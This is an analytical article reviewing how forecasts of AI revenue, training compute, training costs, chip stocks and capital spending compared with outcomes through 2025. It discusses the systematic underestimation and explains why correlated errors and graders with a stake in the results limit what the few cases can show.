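AI Digest, a website that explains AI trends, asked 421 people around the start of 2025 to forecast AI progress over the year. Most were fairly new to the field, but some had strong forecasting records. Their median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025 was $16 billion. Epoch AI puts the actual figure at $30.4 billion, so the median forecast was 47% too low.

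The survey gave the current total as $4.7 billion, based on OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. By December the total was about $6.4 billion. Measured from the December total, the base error is −0.31 and the rate error is −0.33 (forecast growth was 3.4-fold and actual growth was 4.8-fold), so each explains about half of the miss.

Epoch AI attributes more of the error to the growth rate than to the base. Many respondents wrote that they expected revenue to grow two to three times a year, and tripling the correct base gives only $19.2 billion. The dates support this view, because growth of 3.4 times over the 16 months from August 2024 to December 2025 is about 2.5 times a year, in the middle of the range that respondents mentioned. Respondents who knew how old the base figure was and allowed for the extra four months had no base error, so their whole miss came from the growth rate.

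Participants in the Metaculus tournament also predicted how much compute the largest training run would use. For 2025, the median forecast was 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP among the public and 2.9 × 10^25 among a selected group of professional forecasters. Grok 4 used about 5 × 10^26, so the medians were too low by factors of about 8 and 17.

Most of that error was already there in the first year. The public's median forecast for 2023 was 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP and the professionals' was 6.5 × 10^24, but Google's Gemini Ultra reached an estimated 5 × 10^25 that December. That shortfall accounts for about two thirds of the public's log error for 2025 and nearly three quarters of the professionals'. The rest arose because both median forecasts rose only a little over twofold a year between 2023 and 2025.

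Forecasts of what the largest run would cost were also low. Hadshar, in *XPT forecasts on some direct approach model inputs*, reports results from a Forecasting Research Institute tournament. Superforecasters, who have unusually good records on other questions, gave a median of $35 million for 2024, and experts gave $60 million. Epoch AI estimated that the cost had already reached $60 million in 2023. The superforecasters also expected spending to grow by only 6% to 11% a year, compared with Epoch AI's range of 34% to 91%.

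A more recent group came closer in Metaculus' *Forecast 2025 With Future Perfect*. Their median forecast for the cost of the most expensive run was $128 million, and the result was $178 million. The result fell between $60 million and $214 million, the range to which the forecasters had given half of their probability. One result can't show whether such ranges are the right width, because about half of all outcomes should fall outside them.

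### What so few cases can show

The table collects the forecasts that have a usable outcome.

| Forecast | Made | Forecast value | Outcome | Log error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI 2027, chip stock, end of 2025 | April 2025 | 18 million H100e | 20 million | −0.11 |
| AI 2027, chip stock, end of 2026 | April 2025 | 40 million H100e | about 49 million, projected | −0.20 |
| AI 2027, leading company's revenue, end of 2025 | April 2025 | $18 billion | $20 billion | −0.11 |
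| Aschenbrenner, largest run, February 2025 | 2024 | 1.9 × 10^26 FLOP | 4.6 × 10^26 | −0.88 |
| Aschenbrenner, largest run, September 2026 | 2024 | 1.2 × 10^27 FLOP | 5 × 10^26, known runs only | +0.88 |
| Epoch AI, capex, first quarter of 2026 | February 2026 | $155.1 billion | $156.1 billion | −0.01 |
| Analysts, capex in 2025 | Start of 2025 | $289 billion | $416 billion | −0.36 |
| Analysts, capex in 2026 | December 2025 | $527 billion | $777 billion, partly estimated | −0.39 |
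| AI Digest survey, revenue, end of 2025 | Around the start of 2025 | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | −0.64 |
| Metaculus public, largest run in 2025 | By February 2023 | 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP | 5 × 10^26 | −2.02 |
| Metaculus professionals, largest run in 2025 | By February 2023 | 2.9 × 10^25 FLOP | 5 × 10^26 | −2.85 |

Ten of the eleven were too low, which might suggest that people should raise their AI forecasts. But these aren't eleven separate tests. The same boom increased chip sales, capital spending, revenue and training runs, so anyone who underestimated it was likely to be low on all of them. If every pair of errors has a correlation of ρ, then n forecasts tell us as much about the typical bias as

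n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

independent ones. With an assumed correlation of 0.5, eleven forecasts are worth fewer than two. A similar review of internet forecasts at the end of 1996 would also have found them far too low, just before people started to believe that traffic doubled every 100 days.

The forecasts also cover short periods, from a few weeks to about three years, so errors in the growth rate have had little time to build up. AI 2027 has the stock of AI chips growing 2.25 times a year, but the stock recently grew 2.6 times a year. At those rates, the forecast would be 13% too low after one year, and after ten years the actual stock would be more than four times the forecast. None of these cases tests what happens when growth runs into a limit, which is where forecasters disagree most.

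Many of the graders also have a stake in the result. The AI Futures Project graded its own scenario and helped to write the review of the AI Digest survey. Epoch AI checked its own capex projection and produces the chip estimates used to judge whether AI 2027's compute path was right. Dean took his figure for chip efficiency from Epoch AI, and Epoch AI thanks him for comments on the article that gives the total of 20 million. None of this shows that anyone graded unfairly, and both organisations publish enough numbers for others to repeat the work. But the forecasts and outcomes are less independent than they would be if a statistical office had counted the chips.

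The forecasts that people can check are also not representative of the rest. Companies report their capital spending every quarter, so people can check forecasts of it within months. Epoch AI's forecast of the number of models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP is almost impossible to check, and there is no independent count of agents to compare with IDC's forecasts of billions.
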